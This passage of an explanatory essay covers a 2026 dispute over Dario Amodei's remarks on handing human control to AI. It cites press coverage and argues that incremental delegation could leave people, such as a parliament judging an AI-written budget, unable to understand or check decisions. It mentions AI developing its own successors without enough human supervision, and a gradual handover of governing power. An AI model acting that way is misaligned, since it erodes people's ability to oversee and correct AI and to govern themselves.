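Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), reports him saying that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He said he opposes AI governing society, which he distinguished from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI, for example if it develops its own successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

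The public positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Castro points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", takes much the same view as Amodei. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

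The comparison with driverless cars works for tasks where people agree on the aim and can measure the result. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and researchers can count them. The comparison applies poorly to questions such as how to distribute income, because people disagree about what a good result would be. They can't settle that disagreement by showing that an AI is more competent.

People could hand AI much of the power to govern one task at a time, with each handover making sense because the AI did that task better. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that people may stop understanding finance, politics and science. A parliament could keep its right to vote on a budget but be unable to judge it if AI systems had written the budget, the forecasts behind it and the only summary members had time to read.
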